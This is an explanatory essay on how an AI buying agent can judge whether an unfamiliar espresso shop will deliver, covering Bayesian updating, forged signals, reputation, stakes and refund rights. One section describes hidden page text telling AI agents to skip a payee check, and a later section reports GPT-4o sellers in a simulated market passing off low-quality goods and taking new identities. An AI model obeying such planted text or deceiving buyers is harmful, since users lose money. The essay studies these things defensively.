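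An agent that makes many small purchases from one provider can spread the cost of testing across them by checking only a sample. If it plans 10,000 calls at a cent each, 200 hidden checks add $2 to a $100 bill, plus the cost of judging the answers. The operator of the job market makes a similar compromise on payment. It records small tasks on an ordinary ledger, settles them in batches and reserves full escrow for more valuable work.

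## Weighing evidence that the counterparty chose to show

The agent has to combine the espresso shop's reviews, company registration and bank account into one estimate of how likely a $400 machine is to arrive. The shop supplied or arranged much of this evidence, so the agent has to judge how easily a dishonest shop could have produced it too. In the calculations below, a shop is genuine if it will send the machine, and fake if it will keep the money and send nothing. The director who planned to close down therefore ran a fake shop, although the company was real.

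### Updating by odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, is easiest to use with odds. An 80 per cent chance that the shop is genuine means odds of 4 to 1. For each piece of evidence, the agent multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio:

*new odds* = *old odds* × (*share of genuine shops with this evidence* / *share of fake shops with this evidence*)

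To turn odds back into a probability, the agent divides them by themselves plus one. Nobody has measured these shares for espresso shops, so the figures here are assumptions:

1. Before looking at the evidence, the agent gives a shop of this kind an 80 per cent chance of being genuine, or odds of 4 to 1. This starting estimate is the prior.
2. The shop has excellent reviews. So do 50 per cent of genuine shops and 40 per cent of fake ones, which makes the ratio 1.25. The odds become 5 to 1, or 83.3 per cent.
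3. The company register and the payee's name both match. This happens with 90 per cent of genuine shops and 15 per cent of fake ones, so the ratio is 6. The odds become 30 to 1, or 96.8 per cent.

Many fake shops have a page of glowing reviews, so such a page is much weaker evidence here than a matching name on a bank account, even though it looks more impressive.

With a prior of 50 per cent, the same evidence would give only an 88.2 per cent chance that the shop is genuine. The result is the same if the prior stays at 80 per cent but 60 per cent of fake shops pass the match, perhaps because more fraudsters now register companies and open accounts in the companies' names. In both cases the chance that the shop is fake is 11.8 per cent, more than three times the original 3.2 per cent.

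The agent can multiply the two ratios only if a fake shop with excellent reviews is no more likely than other fake shops to pass the match. It may be more likely to pass, because a fraudster who pays for good reviews can probably also afford to register a company. If 30 per cent of the well-reviewed fakes passed, the second ratio would be 3, and the final estimate would be 93.8 per cent.

### How forging cost sets the ratio

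The share of fake shops that display a signal depends largely on how much the signal costs to forge. As with the $300 website, a fraudster can spread that cost over many victims. If $300 of fake reviews help a shop take $40,000 from 100 buyers, the reviews cost $3 per victim, and a single extra order would cover the full $300.

The share of fake shops with excellent reviews may therefore be higher than the assumed 40 per cent. If it were 50 per cent, the reviews would be useless as evidence. At 80 per cent, the ratio would be 0.625, so the reviews would count against the shop and lower the estimate from 80 to 71.4 per cent.

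The cost of forging evidence deters fraud better when the fraudster has to pay it again for each buyer. For example, the agent could ask for the serial number of the machine it will receive, and the manufacturer could confirm that it sold that machine to this shop and that no other buyer has asked about it. A fraudster would then need 100 real machines to convince 100 buyers. Few manufacturers are likely to offer this check for a $400 machine, but it would be more reasonable for expensive equipment.

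Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models how hiring changes when AI makes signals such as cover letters easier to produce. In the model, AI saves weaker applicants more effort than stronger ones, so a slightly better letter no longer shows who is stronger. A strong applicant then has to write a much better letter or provide evidence that AI can't easily replace, such as a supervised work trial. Overall welfare can fall even if employers still identify the best applicants, because those applicants put more effort into proving their ability. Honest shops could likewise have to do more to prove they are honest as agents stop trusting signals that are easy to produce.

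### Several copies of one source

Suppose three comparison sites recommend the espresso shop. The agent has three pieces of evidence if each site ordered a machine and received it, but only one, from the shop itself, if all three rewrote the shop's press release.

Some cases fall in between, such as three reviewers who tested the same machine. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated what such reports are worth when each is right 65 per cent of the time, in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. A single report has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. The table shows the effect of three favourable reports from one source on a shop with a prior of 80 per cent. The last column is 1.86 raised to the power in the middle column, multiplied by the prior odds of 4.

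| Correlation between the reports' errors | Number of independent reports they are worth | Chance that the shop is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 96.2% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 92.0% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 89.8% |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.0 | 88.1% |

Language models often treat copies of a report as independent confirmation. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave four models false claims about invented people, so that the models had little evidence except the reports they were given. The small model Llama 3.2 accepted 6 per cent of the claims after one report and 71 per cent after three identical reports from different outlets. Another small model, phi4, went from 21 to 90 per cent. A note explaining that the three reports came from one wire story made no significant difference to either model, whereas the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims once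 it had the note. All four models are well behind today's best.

Shao and colleagues tested newer models and told them how strongly the reports depended on each other. They found that an instruction to count each source only once can make estimates less accurate. When the reports' errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 test cases, and their estimates got worse because they had been almost exactly right without it. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165 cases, and its estimates improved slightly. An operator should therefore test such an instruction on its own model before using it.

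An agent can't reliably recognise copies by their wording. Metales and colleagues' text-matching tool linked 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints to the original article, but none of the 600 versions that language models had reworded. Bara (2026) proved in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that no method that uses only the reports can always tell copying from independent agreement. Bara also tested a system that treated all reports as independent and estimated a range for an unknown quantity. The range contained the true value 94 per cent of the time with one report, but only 26 per cent of the time with 32 reports based on the same evidence.

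The agent should therefore find out what each comparison site's claims are based on. A site that ordered a machine can give a date and describe what arrived. If the agent can't find out, it is safer to count the three recommendations as one.

### True evidence that the seller selected

A shop can also mislead an agent by choosing which true evidence to show. A bad shop that delivered only 30 of its last 100 orders can still put five testimonials from happy customers on its front page. So can a good shop that delivered 95, so the testimonials have a likelihood ratio of about 1. If the agent instead picked five of the 100 orders at random, the chance that all five had been delivered would be 77 per cent for the good shop and 0.2 per cent for the bad one. Finding that all five had been delivered would then have a likelihood ratio of about 400 in favour of the shop being good.

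The agent should therefore choose the sample whenever it can. It might ask about the five most recent orders instead of accepting references that the shop picked. A marketplace or payment firm is the best source for the list of orders, because the shop could leave out orders it never shipped.

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a sender tried to influence a receiver by choosing verifiable evidence from a larger pool. The results matched the main predictions of the paper's theory. Language models seem to be vulnerable too. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), selected and rearranged true fragments led 12 of 14 models to accept unsupported claims more than 65 per cent of the time.

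### Missing evidence

Missing evidence also has a likelihood ratio. In the example, 50 per cent of genuine shops and 60 per cent of fake ones lack excellent reviews, so the ratio is 0.83 and the estimate falls only from 80 to 76.9 per cent. But 10 per cent of genuine shops fail the register and payee match, compared with 85 per cent of fake ones, so the ratio is 0.12 and the estimate falls to 32 per cent. If the agent couldn't run the check, for example because the user's bank doesn't offer it, it should leave the estimate unchanged.

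An agent may also wonder why a shop hasn't mentioned something. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) models buyers who assume that anything a seller withholds is unfavourable. The reasoning is that sellers with the best news disclose it, so those who stay silent are worse on average. The best of the silent sellers then have a reason to disclose too, and this continues until only the worst are silent.

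An agent can count a seller's silence against it only if the seller has the information and can easily prove it, and buyers know this. An honest shop that opened last week has no delivery record to disclose. The agent should therefore ask for things that almost any genuine shop could supply in a few minutes, such as a returns address, and treat a refusal as a warning sign.

People are often not suspicious enough when someone withholds information. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders withheld unfavourable information and many receivers made this mistake unless they got repeated feedback. An agent could guard against it by listing the evidence it expects before it opens the shop's page, so that it notices what is missing.

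### Signals that agents are known to rely on

A signal becomes less useful once fraudsters learn that agents rely on it, which they can do by experimenting. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites earlier tests in which changes to ratings, prices, product order and wording caused large, predictable shifts in what shopping agents chose.

In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) worked out how to design a test when candidates can cheat. The tester wants to approve only candidates who meet some real standard. Every candidate wants approval, knows how the test works and can secretly pay to look better. Larger exaggerations cost more.

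Suppose a marketplace wants to list only shops that deliver at least 90 per cent of their orders on time. A listing is worth $1,000 to a shop, and faking the delivery record costs $200 per percentage point (these figures are invented). If the pass mark is 90, a shop at 86 will pay $800 to fake the missing four points.

Perez-Richet and Skreta recommend setting the pass mark higher than the real standard. If the pass mark is 95, a shop with a true score of 89 would have to spend $1,200 to get a listing worth $1,000, so it has no reason to cheat. A good shop with a true score of 92 will pay $600 to inflate its score and get listed. The marketplace then approves exactly the shops it wants, although some good shops have to inflate their scores to pass.

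When forging is cheaper, the tester has to accept some mistakes. At $50 a point, a shop at 89 could reach a pass mark of 100 for $550. The recommendation is then to use the highest possible pass mark but approve some substandard shops at random. If the shop at 89 had a 45 per cent chance of a listing without cheating, that chance would be worth $450. It would gain nothing by cheating, since spending $550 to get $1,000 would also leave it with $450. If forging is cheaper still, the tester must also reject some good shops at random, to make faking a top score less attractive. When forging is free, the test is worthless and the tester can rely only on its prior.

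The model assumes that the tester knows what forging costs, announces the test and keeps to it. It also assumes that one large exaggeration costs no more than reaching the same score in stages. A marketplace might roughly meet these conditions, but a shopping agent usually won't. The agent's user is also unlikely to want it to approve doubtful shops at random with $400 at stake.

A higher standard can still help an agent if it is harder for a fraudster to meet. Asking for 4.9 stars instead of 4.5 achieves little when every fake review gives five stars, but two years of confirmed deliveries are harder to fake than two months. Even then, a difficult forgery may be worth the effort if it works on thousands of agents that share the same checks.

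Testers do better if they can see how much candidates are forging, because they can then give less weight to the affected signals. In a simplified version of the model with only two kinds of candidate, the best test that does this keeps at least half the value of perfect information, even when forging is free. An agent that finds 240 suspicious reviews could discount the shop's other praise. But the model assumes that candidates do their own forging, whereas a rival may have planted the reviews.

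*Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) studies an employer who repeatedly tests a worker on probation but can't commit to future decisions. The need to deter cheating limits how intensively the employer can test.

### Text that the counterparty controls

An agent should treat any text that the counterparty controls as a claim to weigh, never as an instruction. This applies to product pages, emails, chat replies, documents and the descriptions on another agent's card, even when the text appears to quote somebody the agent trusts, as in "already verified by your bank". Models easily get this wrong. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that naming a source changes how much weight models give a piece of evidence, even when nothing in the conversation authenticates that source.

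The agent can rewrite each statement to include who made it. For example, "Authorised dealer" becomes "the shop says it is an authorised dealer". The agent then asks how often a fake shop would say the same. If fake shops say it as often as genuine ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the agent should not change its estimate.

Suppose the espresso shop's page contains hidden text telling AI agents to skip the payee check because the shop has already passed it. The agent should run the check anyway. The text is also evidence against the shop, since an honest business has little reason to write it. If 1 in 1,000 genuine shops and 1 in 20 fake ones had such text (invented figures), the likelihood ratio would be 0.02, and an estimate of 96.8 per cent that the shop is genuine would fall to 37.5 per cent. But if the text was in a customer review, a rival could have put it there, so the agent should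 ignore it and not count it against the shop.

An agent can follow a shop's ordinary directions, such as a request to put the order number in the payment reference, because they help complete the purchase the user asked for. If the shop asks for payment into a different account, the agent should treat the request as a claim that the new account belongs to the shop, and check that account too.

### When the figures are guesses

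The prior and the ratios in the example are guesses, so 96.8 per cent is much less exact than it looks. The agent can try a range of values and see which conclusions hold for all of them. The table shows the chance that a shop with good reviews and a successful match is genuine, with the reviews' ratio fixed at 1.25.

| Prior | 5% of fake shops pass the match | 15% pass | 60% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
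| 50% | 95.7% | 88.2% | 65.2% |
| 80% | 98.9% | 96.8% | 88.2% |
| 95% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 97.3% |

A successful match is better evidence than excellent reviews in every cell, as long as fewer than 72 per cent of fake shops can pass it. The agent can therefore run the match first without knowing the exact figure. It can't conclude that the shop has at least a 95 per cent chance of being genuine, because the chance is lower in three of the nine cells. Whether a lower chance is acceptable depends on what the user could gain and lose.

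A language model's estimates of these figures are still guesses. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested models on biological hypotheses. The models could often tell more likely hypotheses from less likely ones, but their stated probabilities poorly matched how often the hypotheses were true.

One precaution is to weaken every ratio by raising it to a power below 1, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) does. With a power of 0.5, the espresso shop's ratios of 1.25 and 6 shrink to about 1.12 and 2.45, and the final estimate is 91.6 per cent. The right power depends on the data, so an operator would have to choose its own.

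An operator whose agents make many purchases can replace the guesses with estimates from its own records. For each purchase from an unfamiliar shop, it should record how the agent found the shop, the price, the result of each check, and whether the goods arrived. Suppose its agents bought from 200 shops they had found through advertisements, and 160 delivered. The prior probability that such a shop will deliver is then 80 per cent. If 144 of the 160 shops that delivered had passed the match (90 per cent), and 6 of the 40 that sent nothing had also passed (15 per cent), the estimated likelihood ratio is 90/15, or 6.

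That estimate is rough because only six fake shops passed. Given sampling error, the true share of fakes that pass could easily be anywhere from 7 to 29 per cent, which would put the ratio between about 3 and 13. A marketplace or card network has many more cases and could publish better figures.

The records also leave out the shops that the agents rejected, just as the taxi drivers never learned about the passengers they refused. The operator could help fill this gap by making small purchases from a random selection of those shops. Because fraudsters adapt, the operator should also give recent purchases more weight and recalculate the ratios regularly.

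## Limiting the loss and giving the counterparty something to lose

Even an agent with good records will sometimes misjudge whether the espresso shop will deliver. It can limit the loss by paying in a way that lets the user recover the money. It can also favour deals in which the shop would lose more by cheating than it would gain.

### Getting the money back

If the machine never arrives, a user who paid by card can ask the card issuer for a chargeback. The issuer takes the money back from the shop's bank, which tries to recover it from the shop. The shop can contest the claim, for instance with a courier's receipt. If the shop has vanished, its bank usually bears the loss, so banks have a reason to vet shops and sometimes to hold back part of their takings.

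The chargeback deadline is often about 120 days after the promised delivery date, and a dishonest shop may invent delays until it has passed. The agent should save the order and the promised date, and file the claim before the deadline. Some buyers also have legal rights. In the United Kingdom, a credit card issuer is jointly liable with the shop for most purchases above £100 and up to £30,000.

A marketplace's guarantee works in a similar way, except that the marketplace decides the claim. It usually covers only payments made through the marketplace, so a buyer who accepts a discount for paying the seller directly gives up the guarantee. If the two sides use escrow, the buyer should choose the escrow service, because fraudsters run fake ones.

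Bank transfers are harder to recover, and the rules depend on the country. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people whom a fraudster tricks into sending a transfer to another UK account, up to £85,000 per claim. The bank can deduct up to £100, about a third of the price of the espresso machine, and can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent. It is unclear how a bank would treat a customer whose AI agent had ignored a warning.

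The British rules cover fraud but not disputes with a genuine business. A buyer might therefore get a refund after paying the director who never meant to ship, but not after paying an honest shop that couldn't deliver because its importer went bankrupt.

Banks in the European Union must refund payments that the customer did not authorise, but they generally don't have to refund payments that a fraudster persuaded the customer to make. American banks generally don't have to refund transfers that the customer authorised either. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on wider refund rights, which do not apply yet and would mainly help customers deceived by somebody impersonating their bank.

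A stablecoin is a digital token designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. A completed stablecoin payment has no built-in chargeback, so the buyer depends on the seller to send the money back.

| Payment method | Who can return the money | When the buyer may get nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Card | The card issuer | The claim is late, or the shop produces convincing evidence of delivery |
| Marketplace guarantee | The marketplace | The buyer paid outside the marketplace |
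| Escrow | Whoever holds the money | The holder is dishonest or releases the money too early |
| UK bank transfer | The buyer's bank, after fraud | The bank treats the case as a commercial dispute, or the payee's account is abroad |
| EU bank transfer | Usually only the payee | The buyer authorised the payment and the bank checked the payee's name properly |
| Stablecoin | Only the payee | The payee refuses or has disappeared |

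Suppose the espresso shop ships nothing. The user loses $400 if the payment was irreversible, or $100 on average if it was made by card and three out of four claims succeed in full. The exposure is $400 either way, because any single claim might fail.

### When a good record keeps a seller honest

Refunds protect the buyer, but they don't necessarily stop a seller from cheating. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when a seller will keep its promises if no court enforces them. They assumed that sellers care only about money, and that once a seller cheats one buyer, every buyer finds out and stops trusting its promises.

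Even under these conditions, a seller will cheat if competition has pushed its price down to its costs, because the future sales it would lose bring no profit. To stay honest, it needs to expect enough profit from later sales. If *r* is the interest rate per period, honesty pays when

*profit from one period of cheating* / *profit from one period of honest trade* < (1 + *r*) / *r*

At 5 per cent, the right-hand side is 21, so an agent should expect a seller to cheat if cheating once would earn it more than 21 times its normal profit.

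Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, also concluded that high-quality goods must sell for more than they cost to produce. The extra profit discourages sellers from cutting quality and repays what they spent on building a reputation. Part of the $440 the familiar retailer charges for the espresso machine may therefore keep it honest. If agents always bought from the cheapest seller, they might remove the profit that makes honesty worthwhile.

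Klein and Leffler add that advertising can signal reliability, because a firm that cheats loses the value of the name it paid to make known. This applies to a firm that has spent $500,000 on its name and needs years of sales to recover the money, but not to the espresso shop with its single advertisement.

A good record restrains a seller only as long as the seller expects to use it. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites research on eBay which found that sellers' negative feedback rose by 44 per cent before they left the site. *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) showed that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards good quality only after a delay. Punishment takes time too, and the director who closed the espresso shop needed only three weeks.

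### Cheap pseudonyms and distrust of newcomers

Klein and Leffler assumed that a firm caught cheating cannot start again in the same industry under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when a cheater can start again under a new name for free.

In the paper's model, strangers meet in random pairs, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Some participants leave after each round and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what a participant has done under their current name, but nobody can tell a real newcomer from a cheat who has taken a new name.

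When names are permanent, participants can keep cooperation going by refusing to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the previous round. But a cheat who can get a new name for free avoids this punishment by returning as a newcomer. Participants could threaten to stop cooperating altogether as soon as anybody cheats, but then a single accident or malicious person would ruin the market.

A more robust arrangement makes newcomers "pay their dues". Established participants sometimes exploit newcomers, who have to accept it, so anyone who starts again under a new name risks being exploited. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better.

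These dues waste a share α / (2 − α) of the possible gains, where α is the share of participants who leave each round. The waste is about 5 per cent if 10 per cent leave, and 14 per cent if 25 per cent leave. Distrust of newcomers would therefore waste more of the gains in a market where agents appear and disappear quickly.

As examples of dues, Friedman and Resnick report that new sellers on eBay might have to accept lower prices, and that people trading cards for the game Magic expected the trader without a reputation to send their card first. An honest new espresso shop might also charge $400 instead of $440 because buyers won't pay a stranger full price, so the discount alone is not evidence of fraud.

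A market could charge an entry fee instead, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may exclude poorer honest sellers. Even a $400 fee, which would hardly discourage somebody planning to steal $20,000, could keep out a person selling a few second-hand grinders.

Friedman and Resnick propose a free pseudonym that its holder cannot replace, and it need not reveal who the holder is. The person hides the pseudonym mathematically, as if sealing it in an envelope lined with carbon paper. The issuer checks that this person has never had a pseudonym before and signs the envelope without opening it. The signature carries through to the pseudonym inside, so the issuer certifies the pseudonym without learning what it is.

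### How many orders make cheating worthwhile

Suppose a seller earns $1,000 a month and values each month's income 5 per cent less than the month before. If it cheats, it earns nothing for three months while it rebuilds under a new name, and then earns $1,000 a month again. Cheating costs it the income from those three months:

$950 + $902.50 + $857.38 ≈ $2,710

Now suppose the seller's customers have paid in advance for espresso machines at $400 each. The seller earns $60 on an honest sale, so stealing the money brings in $340 more per order than delivering. The table shows how many unshipped orders the seller needs before cheating pays, assuming nobody recovers the money or prosecutes.

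| Time needed to rebuild | Cost of cheating | Prepaid orders at which cheating pays |
|---|---|---|
| One month | $950 | 3 |
| Three months | $2,710 | 8 |
| Six months | $5,033 | 15 |
| Never recovers | $19,000 | 56 |

At $60 a machine, this seller has to sell about 17 machines a month to earn $1,000. If it takes payment two weeks before shipping, it holds payment for about eight machines it hasn't shipped. A longer delay between payment and delivery therefore gives a shop a stronger motive to cheat, even if it has behaved well so far. Fake reviews help a shop rebuild its reputation faster, so it loses less by cheating.

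*Tempting the Agent* generalises this comparison. In that model, a seller's record has a quality, meaning how good its ratings are, and a maturity, meaning how much evidence supports them. Both determine how much money buyers entrust to the seller. In each period, the seller can serve its buyers for a fee or steal what it can and continue with a damaged or new record. Cheating pays if

*theft* − *lost stake* − *cost of restarting* + *value of the new start* > *fee* − *cost of tying up the stake* − *cost of good work* + *value of the record*

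The two values are the discounted profits the seller expects afterwards.

A better record increases the value of future business, but it also attracts more money to steal. To find out which effect is stronger, the model considers a seller with no stake whose record changes very slowly. Its temptation grows as its record improves if

*share of the money it can steal* > *fee per dollar* / *discount rate per period*

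The espresso seller keeps the whole of each dollar if it steals and 15 cents if it delivers. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a month, the right-hand side is 0.15/0.05 = 3. That exceeds the 1 it gets by stealing, so a better record makes cheating less tempting. If the seller thinks it might have to close soon and discounts by 20 per cent a month, the right-hand side falls to 0.75, and a better record makes cheating more tempting. The test shows only whether temptation rises or falls as the record improves, so a seller may be more tempted and still do better by staying honest.

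In the model, cheating is usually more attractive when the cheat keeps its old name and some of its good ratings than when it must start again from nothing. A marketplace that lets two years of praise outweigh a week of serious complaints therefore gives its established sellers a reason to cheat.

These results are theoretical and the numbers are illustrative. A buyer's agent will rarely know how much a seller values future profits relative to immediate ones, but it can look for conditions that make cheating more tempting, such as a large discount for paying in advance, a delivery date weeks away or signs that the business is closing.

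### Stakes

A stake increases what a seller would lose by cheating. Suppose the seller that needs three months to rebuild also deposits $5,000 with a marketplace, and the money could have earned 1 per cent a month elsewhere. The deposit reduces its profit to $950 a month. If it cheats, it loses the deposit and three months of that profit, about $7,570. It would need 23 prepaid orders, instead of eight, for cheating to be profitable.

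A stake doesn't have to cover the whole theft, because the seller also stands to lose future business. In one numerical example in *Tempting the Agent*, the seller could steal 70 per cent of the money it handled and normally kept 6 per cent as a fee. A stake of 30 per cent of the money it handled was enough to make cheating unprofitable in every case.

A larger stake also ties up more money. If that is expensive enough, the stake can make cheating relatively more attractive to a seller that handles a lot of business, because it reduces the profit from staying honest. In the slow-changing case, this never turned an honest seller into a cheat as long as honest trade remained profitable after the cost of the stake. The paper leaves open what happens when honest trade is no longer profitable after that cost.

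Honest sellers may also put less effort into their work, because stakes make extra business less profitable and good ratings less valuable. In the model, the best stake is therefore the smallest one that prevents cheating, preferably in a form that earns interest while locked up.

Friedman and Resnick note that forfeitable bonds, unlike entry fees, need a central authority to judge misconduct. The buyer should also find out who receives a forfeited bond and how many others could claim it. If the director had deposited $5,000, his 200 victims would have received $25 each when it was split equally.

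### Staged payment and small first orders

The agent can also reduce what the seller could steal at any one time. It could divide the 40 pages of the $1,200 translation contract into four batches and pay $300 for each. If it pays before each batch, its exposure falls from $1,200 to $300. If it pays afterwards, the translator risks doing $300 of work for nothing. Either way, the agent has to check the work four times. It should at least pay for the last batch after delivery, since the translator has no later payment to expect.

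The agent can't split an order for a single espresso machine into batches. It could offer a $100 deposit and the other $300 on delivery, but many honest shops would refuse because some buyers change their minds, so a refusal is only weak evidence against the shop.

If an office needs 20 machines, its agent can order one first. This would expose a shop that steals at the first opportunity, but a shop that plans ahead could spend $340 to deliver the first machine and then steal the $7,600 paid for the other 19. The second order should therefore be only a little larger than the first.

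The economist Joel Watson and others have modelled this kind of gradual start. In these models, as Friedman and Resnick describe them, either side can leave for a new partner who knows nothing of the past. If new relationships started at full value, a cheat could exploit one partner after another. Starting with low stakes discourages this, because the cheat has to go through the slow start again with each new partner.

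Friedman and Resnick consider slow starts less efficient than dues. Both sides miss out on gains when they trade for low stakes, whereas dues transfer some of the newcomer's gain to the established participant. But an agent cannot set up dues for a whole market on its own, though it can always place a small order.

### Spending caps that grow with experience

An agent that buys regularly could cap each order at twice the largest one the seller has delivered. A patient cheat could deliver orders of $25, $50, $100, $200 and $400, making a profit of about $116 at the espresso shop's margin, and then keep the $800 paid for the sixth without delivering it. Making orders grow more slowly would delay the theft, but the seller would profit from each honest sale in the meantime.

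The problem is worse if thousands of agents use the same rule. A cheat could build a record with 1,000 of them at once and take $800,000 in a day, even if each agent kept to its own cap. Limiting the total requires a shared record, such as the one AgentValve uses to cap what a group of dishonest sellers can take at any moment.

*Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026) proposes rising spending caps for agents that make payments. The paper is one person's draft for internet engineers, not an adopted standard. The caps limit the damage from a rogue or stolen buying agent, but a buyer could also use such caps to limit how much it spends with a seller.

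| Level | Minimum time at the previous level | Limit per payment | Limit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | $10 | $50 |
| 2 | 7 days | $100 | $500 |
| 3 | 14 days | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| 4 | 30 days | $50,000 | $200,000 |

The draft also caps the combined spending of all agents that belong to one developer. Otherwise, somebody could create 100 agents at the lowest level that allows payments and spend $5,000 a day. Payments between a developer's own agents don't improve their scores.

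Sharif acknowledges that an attacker who behaves well for 60 days or more could reach the top level, but suggests that operating honestly for that long may cost more than the fraud brings in. That seems doubtful, because each successful payment earns the same half point regardless of its size, so 60 payments of a dollar would earn the maximum bonus of 30 points out of 100. The limit per payment also rises fifty-fold at the last step. However, the draft flags any payment more than five times the agent's average and requires extra auditing at the top level, so a cheat would have to increase its payments gradually or risk being flagged.

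A safer rule for a buyer's agent is to stop raising the cap once it covers what the user needs. If the agent buys one $400 machine a month, the seller's future profit from those sales is worth $1,140 at a discount of 5 per cent a month, which is more than the $340 it would gain by taking one payment and not delivering. This protection ends when the seller expects the orders to stop.

### A simulated market with warranties

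Lei and colleagues tested whether a stake changes how AI sellers behave. They created a market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model. The market lasted ten rounds, and they ran it five times under each set of rules.

A high-quality item cost the seller $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality item cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. The platform fixed the prices, and buyers discovered the true quality only after paying. A seller could therefore earn $4 by honestly selling a high-quality item or $6 by passing off a low-quality item as high-quality.

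In one version, buyers could only leave a positive or negative rating. In the other, sellers could also attach a warranty backed by a stake, which was $8 if they claimed the item was high quality. A buyer who received a worse item than promised could challenge the warranty for $1 and collect the stake, leaving the seller with a $2 loss on the sale. If buyers challenge more than a quarter of false warranties, sellers earn less on average by lying under warranty than by being honest.

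| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Items sold | 357 | 462 |
| Low-quality items sold as high-quality | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Deceptive sales fell from about 13 to 3 per cent of all sales. The reported profits imply that sellers earned the full $6 on each of the 14 remaining deceptions, so apparently no seller lost a stake. Either the sellers did not put a warranty on those items or the buyers did not challenge them. The threat of losing the stake may have been enough to deter the other deceptions.

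The simulation is a poor test of reputation because the buyers bought every item on offer. They had $600 a round between them, far more than they needed to buy everything the sellers could supply, so no seller lost a sale because of a bad rating. A seller interested only in profit would have lied every time, earning $54 a round instead of $16. The GPT-4o sellers were much more honest than that, possibly because they had been told that a higher rating might attract more buyers.

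Lei and colleagues also asked the sellers in the ratings-only market about their intentions. All of them said they would switch to low quality if this were the final round, and in 63 per cent of answers they favoured taking a new identity to erase a bad record. The questions described the opportunity and offered cheating as one of two answers, so the responses are weak evidence of what sellers would plan unprompted. But the sellers did take new identities about 11 times per run.

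In further runs, the researchers posted messages in the sellers' shared channel about rising platform fees, a price war or an urgent debt. With ratings alone, deceptive sales averaged between 7 and 10 per run, far fewer than the 46 without such messages, perhaps because the sellers could now talk to one another. Warranties reduced deceptive sales to zero under the fee message and to one under the debt message. Under the price-war message, deceptive sales fell only from 9.8 to 8, a difference well within the variation between runs. The platform still fixed prices, so the experiment did not test what sellers do when a real price war removes their profit from honest sales.

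## Deciding whether to proceed, check further, ask or refuse

The agent has now estimated how likely the espresso shop is to send the machine and what the user would lose if it didn't. To decide whether to pay, the agent also needs to know what the user would gain if the machine arrived.

### How sure the agent has to be

Let *G* be the user's gain if the shop is genuine, *L* the average loss if it is fake, and *p* the probability that it is genuine. The average result of buying is

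*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is positive, so the agent should proceed, when

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

The agent has to measure the gain and the loss against the user's best alternative, here the familiar retailer, which charges $440 and is assumed certain to deliver. If the unfamiliar shop delivers, the user saves $40. If it doesn't, the user loses the payment and then buys from the retailer anyway. The loss is $400 if the payment is irreversible, or $100 on average by card, because three claims in four succeed. The thresholds for the probability of delivery are therefore 400/440, or 90.9 per cent, for an irreversible payment and 100/140, or 71.4 per cent, for a card payment.

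The table applies them to estimates based on the earlier likelihood ratios. "Match" means the combined check of the company register and the payee's name.

| Evidence so far | Chance that the shop is genuine | Average result, irreversible payment | Average result, card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent reviews, failed match | 37.0% | −$237.04 | −$48.15 |
| No excellent reviews, match unavailable | 76.9% | −$61.54 | +$7.69 |
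| Excellent reviews, match not yet run | 83.3% | −$33.33 | +$16.67 |
| No excellent reviews, successful match | 95.2% | +$19.05 | +$33.33 |
| Excellent reviews, successful match | 96.8% | +$25.81 | +$35.48 |

With only the reviews as evidence, the agent may pay by card but not by an irreversible method such as bank transfer. After a successful match, either method is acceptable, although the card is still better at the same price. Paying by card saves the user an average of $300 when a shop turns out to be fake, so this protection is worth $50 if the shop is 83.3 per cent likely to be genuine and $9.68 if it is 96.8 per cent likely. A $5 discount for paying by bank transfer is therefore too small. If the shop offers $50 off, the agent should reconsider its estimate before accepting, because a fraudster has more reason than an honest shop to steer buyers away from cards.

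The card threshold depends heavily on how often claims succeed. If only half succeeded, *L* would be $200 and the threshold 83.3 per cent, so an agent that had seen only the reviews would have nothing to gain by buying.

The alternative matters just as much. If no other shop had the machine and it was worth $600 to the user, buying it for $400 would gain $200, and the threshold for an irreversible payment would fall to 66.7 per cent. An agent can reasonably take a bigger risk for something hard to find. Fraudsters can exploit this by advertising goods that have sold out everywhere else, so the agent should probably start with a lower prior that such offers are genuine.

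### What another check is worth

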